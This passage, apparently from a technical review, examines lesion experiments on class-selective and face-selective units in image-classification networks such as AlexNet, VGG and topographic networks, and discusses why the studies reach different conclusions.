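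With hundreds of classes, one will look badly affected by chance, so the drop in the worst-affected class also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose a lesion has no specific effect but turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With 365 classes and 200 test images per class, as in the scene dataset, the largest drop would typically be about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, as in ImageNet, it would be about 9. Drops of 23 and 50 points are much larger than this, but a drop of 10 points on ImageNet might be due to chance.

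As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations onto random new axes, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of all the units instead of a single one. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a real unit did, so the specialisation isn't just a product of searching through many classes for the worst-affected one.

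A unit's selectivity also partly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues used three copies of the network to train a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. The classifier was right for 38% of units in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

### Units that seem to do harm

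*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* goes further than Morcos and colleagues and reports that removing a selective unit slightly improves performance. The experiment deleted units one at a time from two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, each with 4,096 units. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss after its deletion was −0.43 in AlexNet's first fully connected layer but only −0.09 in the second, and VGG-19 showed the same pattern.

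The improvements were tiny and not typical. Deleting the paper's example of a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting its unselective example raised it by 0.293%. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, deletion improved performance for only 597 of the about 2,048 units with above-median selectivity, or 29%. The median deletion across the whole layer made performance slightly worse.

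Even those 597 units were useful for their preferred category, since deleting them usually increased the loss for that category and reduced it for the others. This is expected from the readout arithmetic if a unit raises one class score but also responds to some images from other classes, because deleting it removes support for the right answer in one category and for a wrong answer in many others.

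The "unselective" units in this experiment were unselective only relative to the others. The example unit had a selectivity index of 0.71, so its mean response to the category it responded to most strongly was nearly six times its mean response to the rest. The experiment also tested only the five images in each category that the network classified best, which are the least likely to depend on every unit. When many units were deleted at once, accuracy was highest if the remaining units included both selective and less selective ones. Removing all the selective units to save memory would therefore probably make the network worse.

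### Redundancy and larger lesions

Removing a single unit may not reveal its contribution if other units do the same job. Suppose ten units each add 0.3 to the castle score for a photograph of a castle, and "castle" leads the next class by 2.0. Removing any one of them reduces the lead to 1.7, so the network still answers "castle". The answer changes only when the seventh unit is removed, although all ten contribute equally. Removing the first unit would raise the loss, which depends on the size of the lead, but would not change accuracy.

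Training with dropout can encourage this kind of backup, because the network does better if it doesn't depend on any one unit. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth convolutional layer of their AlexNet, switching off a random half of its channels in each training batch. Lesioning a single unit in that layer then did far less damage to the worst-affected class, though lesions in the layer below did more. A researcher who tests one unit at a time might conclude that the network trained with dropout doesn't use its selective units, when it actually relies on them as a group.

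*Selectivity considered harmful* makes the same objection to single lesions and gives a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues as an example. They confirmed that removing selective units one at a time does little harm, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be beneficial.

Removing more units at once shows how much the recognition of a class can depend on a small group of them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) ranked the 512 channels in one layer of a scene classifier by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts. The network had to tell ski resorts from other scenes, so chance accuracy was 50%.

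| Channels removed | Ski resorts | All scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty channels were therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient. Other classes also relied on a small number of channels. Removing each class's own top 20 reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

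Zhou and colleagues found something similar by removing channels one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels reduced accuracy on the class by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by over 40%, while removing random channels made almost no difference. Both experiments chose channels by the damage their removal caused, so although they show that a class can depend on a small group of units, they don't show that a selectivity score such as d′ would find that group.

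### Lesions of face units

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks on faces and objects together. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in the architecture separated them. The separation increased after the first convolutional layers, according to a figure caption that Medical Xpress (2022) reproduces.

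Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, give the size of the effect in one of these networks, a VGG-16 that recognises 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. Its "face units" are the 20% of channels in the last convolutional layer whose removal does most harm to face recognition, and its "object units" are the equivalent 20% for objects. Removing the face units cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. Removing the object units cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. (Miao and Dobs print the drop for faces as 59.8 points, but their own figures give 62.1.)

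This is strong evidence that the network concentrates face recognition in a minority of its channels. Like the ski resort result, though, it comes from choosing channels by the damage their removal causes, so it can't show that selective units cause the damage. When other researchers ranked the channels of a VGG-16 for faces and objects by d′ and three other measures, even the closest ranking matched the lesion ranking only weakly.

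*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* chose units by their selectivity, using t-tests on a standard localiser separately in each layer of its self-supervised AlexNet. The face units had an average t of 9.3, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on whether the average refers to comparisons with single categories or with all of them combined. It then zeroed every face unit in all seven ReLU layers and measured accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

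ImageNet has no face class, so the experiment could not measure face recognition. Lesioning the face-selective units did the most damage to accuracy on several dog breeds and on objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The experiment used half of the test images to find the ten worst-affected classes and the other half to measure the damage, to avoid picking classes that looked bad by chance. Accuracy on those ten classes fell by 53.2 percentage points after the face lesion but rose by 2.4 points after a lesion of scene-selective units. Lesions of scene, body and word units each harmed different classes, and the changes in accuracy across all 1,000 classes were on average uncorrelated between lesions.

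The more strongly a class normally activated a group of units, the more its accuracy fell when they were removed, with an average correlation of −0.57. Part of this is mechanical, since zeroing highly active units takes more away from the network's response to an image. But the pattern wasn't guaranteed, because later layers might not have used those activations. Removing the same number of random units from each layer produced no such pattern. The random units weren't matched for activation size, so it is unclear how much of the total damage came from removing unusually active units. However, activation size can't easily explain why removing face units harmed different classes than removing scene units.

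So the network relied on these units for the classes that activated them, but it is less certain that it relied on them for faces. A unit tuned to animal faces might well prefer human faces to cars and houses and so pass the localiser, and lesioning it could cause the same damage to the classification of dog breeds. The missing experiment is to repeat the same lesions on a network with a readout trained to recognise people.

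### Why the lesion studies disagree

The studies differ in three choices that each affect the result.

| Study | Basis for choosing or ranking units | Size of lesion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Class selectivity index | One unit or channel | Loss over all classes |
| *Deleting object selective units* | A similar index | One unit | Loss over all classes, then for the preferred one |
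| Zhou and colleagues | Several, including the same index | One channel | Accuracy for each class |
| Miao and Dobs | Damage when removed | 20% of a layer | Accuracy for each task |
| *Contrastive learning* | t-tests on a localiser | All face units in seven layers | Accuracy for each class |

The studies that found selective units unimportant removed one unit at a time and averaged the effect over all classes. Either choice would hide the effect of a group of units that together support a few classes. The studies that found large, specific effects measured classes or tasks separately, and the largest effects came from removing many units together. This evidence suggests that late layers contain groups of similarly tuned units, and that the network depends on each group for a limited set of classes but can usually do without any single unit in it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*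 (2019) also found that some individual units are important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

This account is an inference from different networks, and no single experiment has varied all three choices. A straightforward test would be to rank the units in one network by d′, remove the top 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and record the loss for every class each time, with the same numbers of randomly chosen units removed as a control. If the account is right, loss should rise much faster for the preferred category than for other categories as more units are removed, and removing only the top unit should barely change the average loss.

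None of the studies in the table used d′ to choose units. The class selectivity index gives higher scores to rarely active units like C than to units like D. Removing a rarely active unit can't affect many images, and this alone could weaken the relationship between the index and overall importance. d′ might predict importance better or worse than the index does.

### Training without selectivity and recovering from lesions

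A lesion shows what a finished network depends on. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* addressed that by changing the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

with a negative α to discourage selectivity and a positive α to encourage it. (This α is unrelated to the one that sets smoothness in topographic networks.) Discouraging selectivity improved the accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by over 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could fall to 40% of its usual level without any effect on accuracy, and almost to zero at a cost of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

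The networks could have merely moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units. The paper tested this by searching for the most selective weighted sums of a layer's activations, and found that these had become less selective too.

The result applies less directly to d′. The penalty acts on a ratio of means, which a network can lower by raising a unit's baseline, so a layer full of units like D would count as almost unselective. The paper reports that the penalty also worked on a second measure of selectivity, which makes this explanation less likely, but that measure wasn't d′ because it wasn't differentiable.

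This experiment is consistent with the large lesion effects. A network trained in the usual way can fail when its selective units are lesioned, even if a network trained to do without such units can classify well.

Miao and Dobs found that a network relied on its face and object units, but that the same architecture could perform both tasks without them. Removing the face units lowered accuracy by about 60 points. If Miao and Dobs then retrained the network with faces included, accuracy returned to its original level or above, even when the face units stayed at zero throughout. Accuracy also recovered when both the face units and the object units were permanently missing.

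How the network recovered is unclear, because Miao and Dobs didn't look for new face-selective channels afterward. New ones might have formed in the remaining 80% of the layer, or face processing might have spread across more channels. They also lesioned only the last convolutional layer, so the network could still use face-selective channels in earlier layers. Computing d′ for every channel before and after retraining would help distinguish these possibilities.

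### The untested clusters in topographic networks

Lu and colleagues map where units with high d′ scores for faces, places and tools are, but they report no lesions of those clusters. They instead lesioned the first layer of the All-TNNs, where some regions contain units tuned to many different edge orientations and others contain units that are nearly all alike. They removed 25% of the units, either from the most varied regions or from the most uniform ones, and measured overall accuracy.

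| Network | Intact | Varied regions removed | Uniform regions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |
| Locally connected | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |

In the All-TNNs, removing the varied regions reduced accuracy much more than removing the uniform ones. This is expected if the uniform regions are redundant, because a network can more easily spare a unit surrounded by near-copies. Lu and colleagues describe the loss from removing uniform regions as minimal, which understates the 11-point drop in accuracy in the smoothest network. In the locally connected networks, removing the uniform regions did more damage, but variety was almost constant across their layers, so the two sets of removed units differed little in variety.

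These lesions concern edge orientation and overall accuracy, so they provide no evidence about whether the networks use their category clusters. Lu and colleagues mention lesioning face-selective units as a future use of the model. Places would be easier to start with, because the networks are trained on ten place classes and the experimenter can measure accuracy on those directly.

The test would need a different control from the one for an ordinary network, because neighbouring units in an All-TNN have similar weights, so removing a cluster removes a unit together with most of its substitutes. Removing the same number of units scattered across the sheet would leave many substitutes in place and do less damage for that reason alone. A fairer comparison is to remove a connected patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the layer, with similar total activation. If removing the place cluster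 lowered accuracy on castles and lakes far more than removing such patches did, and had little effect on accuracy for phones and clocks, the network would be relying on the cluster to recognise places.
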